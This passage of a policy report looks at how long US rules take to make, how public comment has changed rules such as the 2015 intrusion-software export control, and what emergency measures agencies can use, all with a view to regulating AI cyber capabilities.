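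The effects of staffing and politics on the timing are harder to isolate. CISA did not cite a staff shortage among its reasons for the May target, but few agencies would volunteer that reason. The presidency also changed parties in January 2025, halfway between the proposal and the deadline. The new leaders inherited their predecessors' draft, and the "streamlining" probably reflects some of their own reservations as well as the public's.

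A rule for frontier AI developers should be easier to make in one respect, because it would bind perhaps a dozen companies, whereas CISA had to consider hospitals, dams, banks and defence contractors at once. But the AI companies can afford excellent lawyers, and a rule on a new subject needs definitions that nobody has tried before.

### How long the average rule takes

Published estimates of how long it takes to make an important US rule range from about one year to more than seven. They differ mostly because researchers counted different rules, started measuring at different points in the process, and reported either an average or a median.

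| Study | Rules | Start of the clock | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 significant rules finished in 2006–08 | The agency's estimate of when work began | Average just over 4 years; range about 1 to nearly 14 |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–14 | First listing in the government's regulatory agenda | Median 401 days |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, over 20 years of agenda data | First listing in the agenda | Average 2.4 years; 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 |

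GAO picked two rules at random from each of eight offices. Half of the sample came from four offices that handle food, drugs, air and water, where rulemaking is slow. EPA's rules took five and a half years on average and those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took seven, while the SEC's took just over one. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all rules, and agencies had issued more than 7,000 in the period it drew from. A separate study of the FDA's most important rules from 2000 to 2012 found a similar figure for that agency, a median of 7.3 years (Medical Xpress, 2014).

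The *Regulation* study covers far more rules and weights them equally, so agencies that issue many rules dominate the result. One of these is the agency that runs Medicare, whose median was just over a year. Many of its rules update last year's payment rates, which is much easier than regulating something for the first time. EPA's air office typically needed two and a half years. The sample also includes 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal, many of them interim final rules. Excluding all 22 raises the median from 401 to 440 days.

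Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours stronger regulation, measured the same broad class of rules from the same starting point in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) but found that they took more than twice as long. Its figures are averages, which a few very slow rules can raise without moving the median. In the *Regulation* sample of 361 rules, six took more than ten years and another 34 took more than five. Those 40 rules contribute at least 230 years to the total, which adds more than seven months to the average. Nearly half of the rules in the sample took less than a year.

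Public Citizen also found that delays were growing, with an average of 3.8 years for rules finished in early 2016. This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. GAO notes that agencies finish more rules in the last months of an outgoing administration when the White House is about to change parties. If officials clear out old projects before they leave, the average age of finished rules rises even when nobody is working more slowly. In the worst case, a rule to protect workers from silica dust took more than 19 years. (The American Action Forum, a critic of heavy regulation, accused Public Citizen of excluding data and drawing arbitrary timelines in another study of how long rules take.)

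Scholars disagree about whether procedure slows rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, examined rules from all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedure systematically held agencies back. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) says a similar analysis by the same two researchers contrasts sharply with the prevailing view among administrative lawyers. In reply to a related paper of theirs, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* points to the many specialists who know particular agencies well and believe the slowdown causes serious problems.

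Both sides could be right, because procedure might cause long delays for the few rules that matter most even if it barely affects the typical rule. Public Citizen found that economically significant rules, which need the fullest analysis, took 41% longer than average. But these rules are also harder to write and more likely to start a political fight, so the comparison cannot show that the analysis causes the delay. Legal Planet's post concludes that nobody has hard evidence on how much of the delay comes from technical difficulty, procedure or politics.

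There is better evidence that agencies finish rules faster when officials make them a priority. After Congress passed two large laws in 2010, on banking and on health insurance, agencies finished 61 major rules under them by the end of 2012. *Regulation* treats this as proof that officials can move quickly when they want to, but adds that hurried rules tend to rest on worse analysis. *A Race for the Regs* uses data from 1997 to 2014 and finds that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when a statute sets a deadline. Agencies can still miss these deadlines, and CISA has missed the one in CIRCIA by more than a year.

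Finishing in 401 days therefore looks faster than typical for a first rule on frontier AI models. Officials told GAO that rules on complex or new subjects usually take longer than routine ones. Two to four years seems more likely unless the White House pushes hard for the rule.

### Two proposals that stalled in 2024

All of these estimates cover only rules that agencies finished, so they make the process look more reliable than it is. They leave out rules that agencies started but never completed, including two Department of Commerce proposals on AI cyber capabilities.

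Commerce published the first proposed rule, which covered cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power), on 29 January 2024. According to Blank Rome, providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. They would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyber attacks, and Commerce could restrict access for certain foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge, said the rule was meant to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services against the United States.

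The proposal was already late when it appeared. It was meant to carry out an executive order from 2021 as well as President Biden's AI order of October 2023 (Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment (JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024)). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, almost eleven months after the comment deadline (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024)).

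The second proposal, which Commerce published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, applied to AI developers themselves. Companies training models above set technical limits would have had to report every quarter on their work, their security measures and the results of their safety tests, explicitly including tests of whether a model could find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. If the rule had taken effect in 2025, the government would have had a legal right to such results well before Mythos Preview appeared.

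Commerce allowed 30 days for comments, to 11 October. The proposal had still not become a rule when AGORA copied it in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). In January 2025, just over three months after comments closed, Trump took office and repealed the Biden order on which the proposal rested (DLA Piper, 2025). The repeal removed the instruction to use Commerce's legal power under the Defense Production Act of 1950 but left the power itself in place, so a later administration could try again.

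The Commerce proposals depended on presidential orders that the next president was free to cancel. CISA's CIRCIA rule also passed from one administration to the next and was also behind schedule, but a statute required CISA to finish it. If a rule takes two to four years, there is a good chance of an election before it is finished.

Commerce got some of the information sooner through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models. That was 88 days after the Biden order and more than seven months before Commerce proposed the reporting rule. However, the survey reached only companies that Commerce had identified, and it did not require them to keep reporting, even though models change so fast that the answers are of little use a year later.

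### How far capabilities move while an agency writes

If a rule takes time T and a capability doubles every d months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) while the agency works. With T = 401 days and d = 6 months, T/d is about 2.2, so the capability grows about 4.6-fold. The best current estimate of d for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is four to six months. AISI's older estimate of eight months is a check in case progress slows.

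| Time to make the rule | d = 4 months | d = 6 months | d = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days (a deadline in the frontier AI bills) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 401 days (*Regulation*'s median) | 9.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 2.4 years (Public Citizen's average) | 147 | 28 | 12 |
| 4 years (GAO's average) | 4,096 | 256 | 64 |

The choice of doubling time makes little difference at 180 days but changes the result by a factor of 64 at four years. The four-year calculation also assumes that an exponential trend continues for that long, so the bottom row supports little more than the conclusion that models would be unrecognisable by then. In the middle of the table, growth of 4.6 times would extend Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon to about an hour and a quarter, and growth of 28 times would extend it to about seven and a half hours, a full working day.

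T should start on the day the government decides to act if the question is whether a rule will arrive before a capability spreads. It should start later if the question is whether the rule's definitions will still fit, because an agency can revise its draft along the way. Once the final draft is at OIRA, up to 90 days of review and 60 days of waiting remain. The capability would grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.3 in those five months, which a sensible agency could allow for. But an agency that revises its definitions heavily after the comment period may need to publish a second proposal, and any later amendment generally has to go through notice and comment again.

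None of these factors measures harm. A model that can handle tasks 4.6 times as long does not cause 4.6 times as many break-ins, because the damage also depends on how many people want to attack, who can get the model, and how quickly defenders patch with its help. Harm could therefore grow much more slowly than the score. It could also jump when a model crosses a practical threshold, such as finishing a whole attack without help. A model that stalls 90% of the way through an intrusion may steal nothing until a slight improvement lets it finish. The formula shows how much the technology will have changed since the rule was drafted, but that change alone is no reason to think the rule will be useless.

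Some duties hardly go out of date as models change. A hospital's duty to report a break-in is the same whether a person or an AI agent broke in. A quarterly report on test results covers whatever model the company has built that quarter, and a cloud provider can check a customer's identity without knowing anything about the latest model. The numbers and definitions that decide who has a duty do go out of date. Biden's order defined the models it covered partly by size, requiring at least tens of billions of parameters. Commerce planned for this problem by tying its proposed duty to separate technical conditions, which it expected to update as the technology changed.

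Until the delayed CIRCIA rule takes effect, CISA depends mostly on companies that choose to report. The rule's 72-hour limit may also become outdated sooner than the duty to report. Congress chose that limit in 2022, before models like Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit within hours. CISA plans to use the reports to warn other organisations about attacks in progress, but a warning based on a report filed on the third day may reach the next victim too late.

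## What public comment changes in a rule

Answering comments can take an agency more than a year, so a government in a hurry will be tempted to skip public comment. What it would lose depends on how comments change the rule.

### What comment is for

In 2012, GAO summarised several reasons American courts and scholars have given for public comment. Comment improves rules because outsiders know things the agency doesn't. It gives people whom a rule will bind a fair chance to object before it does. It also makes unelected officials answer for their choices, because they have to give their reasons in public.

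Agencies have a duty to answer significant comments, and *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025) examines the legal basis for that duty. The replies become part of a public record, which judges read if somebody sues. An agency that answers a serious objection well has already written much of its defence. Skipping the replies could save a year, but a court may then strike down the rule because the agency ignored a serious objection.

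### The control on "intrusion software"

The closest precedent for a rule on AI cyber capabilities is an attempt to restrict the export of hacking tools. The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, to add such software to its list (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The Arrangement cannot bind its members, so each country had to write the control into its own law.

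Wolf (2016), who ran export controls at the US Department of Commerce, says the intended targets were companies such as Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France. But the negotiators had to describe a kind of product, so they defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or make a program run instructions from outside. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, because otherwise anyone with an infected computer could become an illegal exporter by forwarding an email. Instead they controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it. The definition did not depend on whether the computer's owner had agreed to the intrusion, so it covered software used by hired security testers as well as by spies.

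The Commerce Department did not have to ask for public comment on this rule, because US law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment. The department normally puts Wassenaar changes straight into a final rule, but while drafting this one, officials began to worry that it might reach much further than they or their expert advisory committees had understood. On 20 May 2015 they published it as a proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015), and gave the public 60 days to comment. They admitted that they did not know what its impact would be and asked whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

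The draft was also stricter than it had to be. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would by default have refused one for anything that included or supported zero-day exploits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the Wassenaar Arrangement did not require this and that Britain's version did not restrict vulnerability reporting (EFF (2015)).

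### What security researchers told the government

During the comment period, the bureau published answers to common questions. It said it knew of no defensive products the rule would cover except tools for penetration testing, in which a company has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, replied with a list of others. One was the sandbox, a sealed environment where analysts run a captured virus to study it, and which has to communicate with the virus. Another was a tool Cisco had recently released, which broke into a piece of ransomware to recover the victims' files and met every part of the definition. The rule would also have covered programs that find flaws automatically and generate exploits to prove they are real. Mythos Preview now does this when it attaches a demonstration exploit to a bug report.

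Bratus also corrected a mistake about how researchers work. The bureau had assured them that they could still send each other malware samples without a licence. But researchers learn much more from an explanation of why an exploit works and how to find others like it. The draft controlled many such explanations unless they were public, so giving a controlled explanation to a foreign graduate student in the United States would have counted as an export.

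Martin and Willis (2015), of Google, expected the company to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because the rule could cover emails, bug trackers and even some conversations between colleagues. McGuire (2016), a vice president of the antivirus company Symantec, told Congress that antivirus products hook into an operating system much as rootkits do. Rootkits are programs that run hidden from the user, and the draft rule also presumed that licences for them would be denied. She added that some firms use exploits to deliver patches to abandoned software.

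These companies had money at stake, and an estimate like Google's is hard to check. The technical objections are stronger evidence because anyone who knew how a sandbox works could check them against the definition without trusting whoever made them.

By the deadline, Commerce had received more than 260 comments, nearly all of them negative. The bureau later put the total at almost 300. Not all critics wanted to abandon the control. A joint submission from civil-society groups (EFF, 2015) described human rights abuses by buyers of surveillance tools and recommended ways to narrow the rule.

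### Which clauses changed

Commerce withdrew the proposal but could not fix all of it alone, because some of the worst wording came from the 2013 agreement. In December 2015, 125 members of Congress urged the White House to renegotiate the control or revise it heavily. Langevin (2016), in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, told the House that the administration's decision to renegotiate became public on 29 February 2016. The other Wassenaar members rejected narrower wording in December 2016 and accepted it a year later. The change was not due to the comments alone, because Congress clearly helped, though some of the 125 members had also submitted comments.

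The new text entered US law through *Information Security Controls*, an interim final rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published on 21 October 2021.

| Subject | Proposal of May 2015 | Interim final rule of October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Those designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Those designed to generate, command and control, or deliver it |
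| Technology for developing intrusion software | Controlled | Controlled, except when people share it to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident |
| Software updates | No exception | Exception for tools limited to updates that the system's owner or administrator authorises |
| Need for a licence | Every country except Canada | Some listed countries, and certain buyers in others, especially governments |
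| Zero-day exploits | Presumption against a licence | No such presumption |

The changes on tools, technology and updates came from the renegotiation. The United States could have made the other two changes by itself in 2015, since it had chosen those terms. The 2021 rule also addressed consent by barring exporters from using its general permission if they have reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a system without the owner's authorisation.

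The bureau expected the new rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year from all exporters, whereas Google alone had predicted thousands under the old one. Google may have exaggerated, and the bureau may have been too optimistic. One commenter called the bureau's estimate of the yearly cost, $2,520, far too low. But unless both predictions were badly wrong, the burden fell substantially.

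The bureau received only 12 comments in a second round, on the 2021 rule. The Federal Register (2022) records that the bureau clarified a vague definition of government buyers and rewrote a clause whose double negatives had confused people. It refused one company's request to drop the licence requirement for people who act on behalf of certain governments. The company feared checking for such links would discourage work with foreign researchers, but the bureau thought dropping the requirement would let those governments obtain the tools.

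### What the delay cost

The US control took effect on 7 March 2022, almost seven years after the proposal. The comment period lasted only 60 days. Renegotiation had succeeded by December 2017, 31 months after the proposal, and Commerce then took 46 months to publish the agreed text as a US rule. Nothing in the 2015 comments explains a wait that long, so it would be unfair to blame public comment for the whole delay.

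In the meantime, the United States did not apply a control that its partners did. Van Diepen (2016), a State Department official, said that by January 2016 most other members had applied it for over a year "without apparent controversy". An American negotiator later wrote in The Hill that every other member had applied it. This is some evidence against the commenters' worst predictions, although at least Britain's version was narrower than the American draft. Van Diepen also warned that the United States needs to keep its own commitments if it wants other countries to keep theirs.

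It is harder to say whether the delay led to more spying. The companies Wolf named were European, so an American rule would not have covered most of their sales. The EU adopted the control in 2015, but Hinck notes that revelations of European sales to Middle Eastern dictators continued. A US rule in 2015 might therefore have prevented little. If so, the delay did little harm compared with the damage the original draft could have done to defenders.

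An AI rule would be outdated after the same delay. The 2013 definition, with amendments, was still usable in 2022 because it described what hacking tools do, which had not changed much. If the current pace continued, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double at least 13 times over a similar period.

### How much comments change other rules

The intrusion-software rule was an extreme case. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a dispute among scholars about what comment does in ordinary cases. Some think it is mostly for show, because the agency has already made its decision. Others think agencies do learn from comments, even if the commenters don't represent the public as a whole.

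The largest recent set of figures comes from *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, by Leahey, who teaches law at Drexel University. He used software to extract from US rules published between 2016 and 2026 every sentence that told someone what they must, must not or may do, then compared 954 proposals with the final rules that followed. Only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 reappeared with changes, and the final rules contained about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposals. Agencies turned a "must" into a "may", or the reverse, in only about 0.6% of the surviving obligations. Leahey concludes that the process filters obligations more than it edits them line by line.

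These figures show that proposals change a great deal, but not that comments cause the changes. Agencies also revise drafts after White House review, after a change of president, or because their own lawyers find problems. Leahey's software compares wording rather than meaning, so it counts a thoroughly rewritten duty as one removal and one addition. About 57% of the Treasury's proposed obligations survived, compared with 19% of the Interior Department's. Leahey suggests that some agencies may revise more before they publish a proposal.

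The method may also miss the cases where comments matter most, because a proposal that an agency abandons has no final rule to compare it with. The intrusion-software proposal predates Leahey's data, but a similar one today would drop out of the sample if the agency withdrew it.

GAO found more direct evidence in a study of major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal. Agencies often improved these rules when they answered comments afterwards. So the view that public comment is window dressing is too cynical, though nobody has a good estimate of how much of Leahey's 68% the public caused.

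His results also give less reason to hope that companies will speed up regulation by complying as soon as they see a proposal. If only a third of the proposed obligations survive, a developer has good reason to wait for the final text.

### Whose comments count

Businesses have more lawyers than anyone else in the process, and there is evidence that agencies listen to businesses more. In a 2006 study of almost 1,700 comments on rules from 1994 to 2001, Yackee and Yackee found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. This may partly be because businesses have better information, since a company can often say exactly which clause will cause trouble and why. But the company also has a stake in the rule, so an agency would find it hard to tell helpful information from self-interest.

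Human rights and internet freedom groups, as well as industry, opposed the draft intrusion-software rule. Comments on a rule for frontier models could be more one-sided. A few developers know most about what their models can do, while the hospitals and small companies that those models might attack have little to say about test methods and few staff to write comments. An agency could partly correct for this by asking these organisations directly what they need to know and how quickly they can patch.

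Another objection is that comments arrive after officials have made up their minds. In the intrusion-software case, they did come late. Commerce asked for comments 17 months after the Wassenaar members had agreed on the wording, and McGuire knew of no consultation with the US security industry before then. The comments still worked, but they would have been easier to act on in 2013, when the negotiators could have changed the text before anyone had adopted it.

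### Rules that involve secrets

A rule on AI cyber capabilities may depend on information that the government does not want to publish. According to Semafor, the White House said in August 2026 that it had talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models, but that it did not plan to publish the details. The government asks developers to submit their most powerful models for this assessment 30 days before release.

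AI safety advocates criticised the decision. Semafor's columnist, who defends it, concedes that governments don't approve medicines by secret methods or keep car safety tests secret, and that complete secrecy gives the public no reason to trust the assessment. But he thinks there is not much to hide yet, because the science of testing models is young and nobody expects an official to certify one as safe. In his view, the real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could help it with both cyber attack and defence. He argues that it would want to keep such knowledge private anyway.

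His defence is persuasive for the test tasks and for the flaws that models find. If the government published the tasks, developers could train their models on them and the scores would mean little. If it published unpatched flaws, attackers could use them. But a framework must also specify which models it covers, what result causes concern, who decides and how long the decision may take. Developers need this information to plan a release, and attackers would gain little from it. Secrecy would be even harder to defend if Congress made the framework binding, because companies cannot knowingly comply with a threshold that is kept from them.

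The newness of the science is also a weak reason for secrecy, because immature methods benefit most from outside criticism. In 2015, outsiders found serious mistakes in the intrusion-software control within 60 days, even though the Commerce Department and its expert advisers had worked on it for more than a year.

### Ways to take comment earlier or faster

An agency can publish a request for information before it has written a draft. If Commerce had done this when the idea first reached Wassenaar in 2012, it might have avoided two rounds of renegotiation. But people give vaguer answers when they have no text to examine. Bratus, for example, needed a written definition to show that a sandbox met it. Officials can avoid this problem by attaching a rough draft to their questions, or by showing outsiders several drafts, as the EU did with its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

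Shortening the comment period saves less time than it seems to. A bipartisan Senate bill in 2017 would have required comment periods of at least 30 days, or 60 for major rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Who Opposes the (Revised) Regulatory Accountability Act?* (2026). Cutting the period from 60 days to 30 saves a month, during which the length of tasks models can complete grows 12% to 19% at current rates. The cut mainly hurts people without full-time lawyers. An agency would probably save more time by getting better comments. Commerce published answers to common questions while people were still writing comments, so they could respond to what officials meant. CISA, by contrast, held its town halls on CIRCIA two years after the proposal.

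For secret material, the government could convene a panel of outside experts with security clearances to examine and criticise the test tasks within weeks. But the intrusion-software case suggests that a panel alone may miss problems. Commerce already had committees of private-sector experts, and they had not seen how far the control might reach, though they later helped the bureau estimate costs and write guidance for exporters. A panel for AI tests would need people who defend ordinary networks and people who build open-weight models, as well as staff from the leading developers. Even a good panel could not make the process fair to companies that never see its advice.

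Officials can also publish a summary of a secret test and invite comment on it. AISI's account of Zero Energy gave success rates, costs and the conditions that made the attack easier, including AISI's own mistake with the router. Outsiders could judge from this how much the result proved. Under its 2021 rule, Commerce similarly required anyone whose comment contained business secrets to supply a public version as well. The White House could do the same with its framework by publishing the coverage, thresholds and time limits and withholding the tasks.

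## Binding measures issued before public comment

When an agency can't wait for public comments, US law sometimes lets it impose binding requirements first and take comments afterwards, or not at all. The government has used several such powers, covering chemical plants, pipelines, AI chips and its own unpatched software. In each case it issued binding requirements long before an ordinary rule could have appeared, but what happened afterwards varied much more.

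### Who can skip comment, and for how long

An interim final rule is a complete regulation that takes effect without a proposal. To skip the proposal, an agency needs a legal reason, which can be a statute that tells it to do so, an exempt subject such as foreign affairs, or "good cause", meaning that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Administrative Procedure Act does not define these three terms. GAO explains that in practice agencies call comment impracticable when a deadline is close, unnecessary when comments could hardly change anything, and contrary to the public interest in an emergency. The agency must state its reasons in the published rule. If it finds good cause, it can also waive the usual 30- or 60-day wait, so the rule can bind on the day it appears.

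Agencies use direct final rules for routine matters. The agency publishes the rule with a future effective date and must withdraw it if anyone submits an adverse comment, so a single developer could stop a direct final rule on AI by objecting to it.

The head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue a security directive without notice or comment if he or she decides that it is needed immediately to protect transport. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board ratifies it, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025). The board consists of cabinet members, the Director of National Intelligence and a representative of the National Security Council, so one part of the executive branch checks another.

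Orders to a single company need a specific statute too, such as export law. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia, the chipmaker, that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The order applied at once, and the general rule followed six weeks later. No comparable power covers the release of AI models in general, although the FRONTIER Act would create emergency orders for frontier AI.

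The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies through CISA. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) notes that these directives don't apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems.

| Instrument | Time to take effect | How long it lasts | How a court can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | On publication, if the agency waives the wait | Until the agency replaces or repeals it | By rejecting the reason for skipping comment, or on any ground that would defeat an ordinary rule |
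| TSA security directive | Within days of signing | 90 days, or until its expiry date if the board ratifies it | An appeals court can review it if someone petitions within 60 days |
| Export order to a named company | On receipt | Until the Commerce Department withdraws it | Rarely, because export law excludes most ordinary judicial review |
| Directive to civilian agencies | On issue, often with phased deadlines | Until CISA revokes it | Rarely, because the agencies it binds don't normally sue and outsiders would struggle to show that it injures them |

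When an agency loses in court for issuing a rule without public comment, judges can leave the rule in force while the agency takes comments, especially if removing it would cause disruption.

### How often agencies do this, and whether they answer

GAO reviewed 116 interim final rules and 12 direct final rules that agencies issued between 20 January 2013 and 20 January 2025. All were "major", meaning that they had large economic effects, and together they made up about 11% of the major rules in those years. Eleven of the direct final rules set energy or water standards, and the other concerned food oils. The agencies found no comment that required them to withdraw any of these 12 rules.

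Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules (71%), often on more than one ground. They called comment contrary to the public interest in 75 rules, impracticable in 53 and unnecessary in 13. Agencies relied on another statute in 53 rules, some of which also cited good cause. They invoked the exemption for military and foreign affairs in only three.

The pandemic inflated these numbers. Agencies issued 45 fast rules in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with three to ten a year before the pandemic. But even excluding the 55 rules that responded to COVID-19, agencies cited good cause for 41 of the remaining 61.

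Agencies asked for comments after issuing 115 of the 116 interim final rules (99%), up from 63% in GAO's earlier study of major rules issued without a proposal. They received comments on 109 rules (94%), including more than 120,000 on one. Agencies have a legal reason to ask for comments. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld two final rules that had begun as interim ones, because the interim versions contained everything a proposal must contain and the agencies had then taken comments.

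It is less clear whether anyone acted on the comments. Agencies later reissued 52 of the rules as final rules and documented how they had considered the comments in 49 of them, or 42% of all 116 rules. The other 64 had no later final rule, so GAO could not tell whether agencies had considered the comments. Some of the 64 were probably temporary measures that nobody needed to finalise, and some came late in the period. Still, an agency has much less reason to reply quickly when its rule is already in force than when it must reply before finishing the rule.

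Urgency can displace cost-benefit reporting as well as public comment. Only 18 of the 55 rules issued to relieve the effects of COVID-19 reported their expected costs and benefits, compared with 38 of 41 interim final rules from before the pandemic. Most of the rules without this information came from a single loan programme for small businesses, so the gap is better evidence about emergencies than about interim final rules in general.

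GAO did not judge whether the agencies' claims of good cause were justified, and courts never reviewed most of these rules. The agencies' frequent use of good cause is therefore weak evidence that a judge would accept the same claim for an AI rule.

### Chemical plants: six months to a rule, sixteen years of renewals

In October 2006, a spending law required the Department of Homeland Security to issue an interim final rule on the security of high-risk chemical plants within six months. Despite the tight deadline, the department sought public comment first. It published draft text that December, took comments for about six weeks, and published the rule in April 2007.

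The rule set performance standards, including one for cybersecurity, and let each plant choose how to meet them. The statute had forbidden the department to reject a plant's plan for lacking a particular security measure. This made the rule easier to write in six months, because nobody had to decide which fence or firewall suited every plant in the country, but it also left much of the difficult work for later.

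Most plants had nothing to do in April 2007 because their duties depended on a list of chemicals and quantities, which the department opened to comment and finished in November. The first filings were due in January 2008, more than 15 months after the law passed. Officials then had to review the plants' security plans one by one, and in 2013 federal auditors estimated that this would take another seven to nine years. The rule was still fairly quick to require the first compliance, but slow to get plants' security plans approved.

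The rule's legal basis was also temporary. The 2006 law was a stopgap that would have expired after three years. Congress kept extending it, then passed a fuller law in 2014. That law expired on 28 July 2023, after the House had voted overwhelmingly for an extension but the Senate had not passed it. CISA, which by then ran the programme, could no longer enforce the rule or inspect plants under it, even though no court had found fault with the rule and no agency had repealed it.

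### Pipelines: a directive in 20 days and a rewrite in a year

On 7 May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline for about a week. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had published only voluntary guidelines on pipeline cybersecurity and did not track who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

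TSA issued its first directive on 27 May, 20 days after the attack. It required critical pipeline operators to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator available at any hour, and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive, on 19 July, prescribed specific technical measures.

Trade associations objected to TSA's second pipeline directive, saying that the agency had consulted them too little and that measures written without regard to each company's systems could disrupt operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* reports that TSA received more than 380 requests to use alternative measures, a number the agency called unprecedented. The requests overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team, according to a Politico report that SecurityWeek cites.

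Operators had an interest in complaining, and none of them told TSA that a requirement had disrupted their operations. The number of exceptions they requested is better evidence that the rule was a poor fit. If TSA had to consider hundreds of exceptions for a small number of companies, it had written the general requirement too narrowly, and a short consultation would probably have revealed this.

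TSA accepted much of the criticism. In May 2022 it extended the incident reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24. On 21 July 2022 it replaced the prescriptive directive with one that set outcomes. For example, operators had to keep industrial systems running safely if office systems were compromised, and to patch according to risk. They could propose their own methods for TSA to approve. TSA (2022) said it had written this version with extensive industry input, and promised to begin an ordinary rulemaking.

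That rulemaking was still unfinished in June 2026. TSA sought early comments in 2022 and published its proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, in November 2024. Comments closed on 5 February 2025. The proposal would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipeline operators; most of the others are railways and bus companies. It would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service thought the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay the final rule further.

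Issuing the rule first and then fixing it took less than 15 months from the attack, while ordinary rulemaking took 42 months just to produce a proposal. Pipeline operators had a workable rule in 2022 that they would otherwise still be waiting for. This is the best argument in any of the cases for issuing a rule first and correcting it later, though the outcome depended on TSA's willingness to rewrite the first version when it fitted badly.

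The drawback is that the duties rest on an emergency power that officials must keep renewing. Each directive has had an expiry date, typically a year away, and TSA has issued more than twenty for pipelines and railways since 2021. By September 2025 the main pipeline directive had reached version 02F, according to Dragos (2025), an industrial security company. The renewals have helped TSA update the text, but the statute allows a directive when the agency must act immediately. That urgency gets harder to argue every year, particularly when TSA has had time to write an ordinary rule and hasn't finished it.

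### The AI diffusion rule: four months from publication to rescission

The Commerce Department published its AI "diffusion" rule as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule would have sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could have bought advanced AI chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could import, and countries under arms embargoes would have remained largely cut off. The rule also brought model parameters under export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and exempted models whose developers had already published the parameters.

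Export law exempts such rules from notice and comment, so Commerce did not need to show good cause for skipping it. The same exemption covered the intrusion-software rule, but officials chose to seek comments first. This time they invited comments for 120 days after publication. The comment period ended on 15 May, the same day that companies had to start complying with most of the rule.

Companies never had to comply, because on 13 May the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The new leadership said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with the dozens of countries it had put in the middle group. Nvidia and Oracle had objected publicly in January.

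Commerce issued the diffusion rule without a proposal, under an exemption from notice and comment, and this made the rule easier for the next administration to drop. An agency normally needs notice and comment to repeal a regulation, just as it does to make one, and it has to explain why the evidence in the record no longer persuades it. The same exemption let the new administration abandon the rule without a proposal. The missing comment period does not fully explain the outcome, because the new administration disliked the policy itself and might have dropped a better-drafted version too.

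Repeal may become faster for ordinary rules as well. GAO notes that a presidential memorandum in April 2025 directed agencies to repeal certain regulations they considered unlawful, and to do so without notice and comment where good cause allows. If courts accept this, a rule that went through full public comment will lose some of its protection against repeal by a new president.

### From three weeks to three days for the worst flaws

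Of these measures, only CISA's new patch deadlines respond directly to the recent jump in AI cyber capabilities. In early May 2026, officials were considering a three-day limit for fixing actively exploited flaws because they were worried about Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Insurance Journal's *CISA Weighs Cutting Deadlines to Fix Digital Flaws Amid Worries Over AI* (2026). CISA issued the directive about five weeks later, on 10 June.

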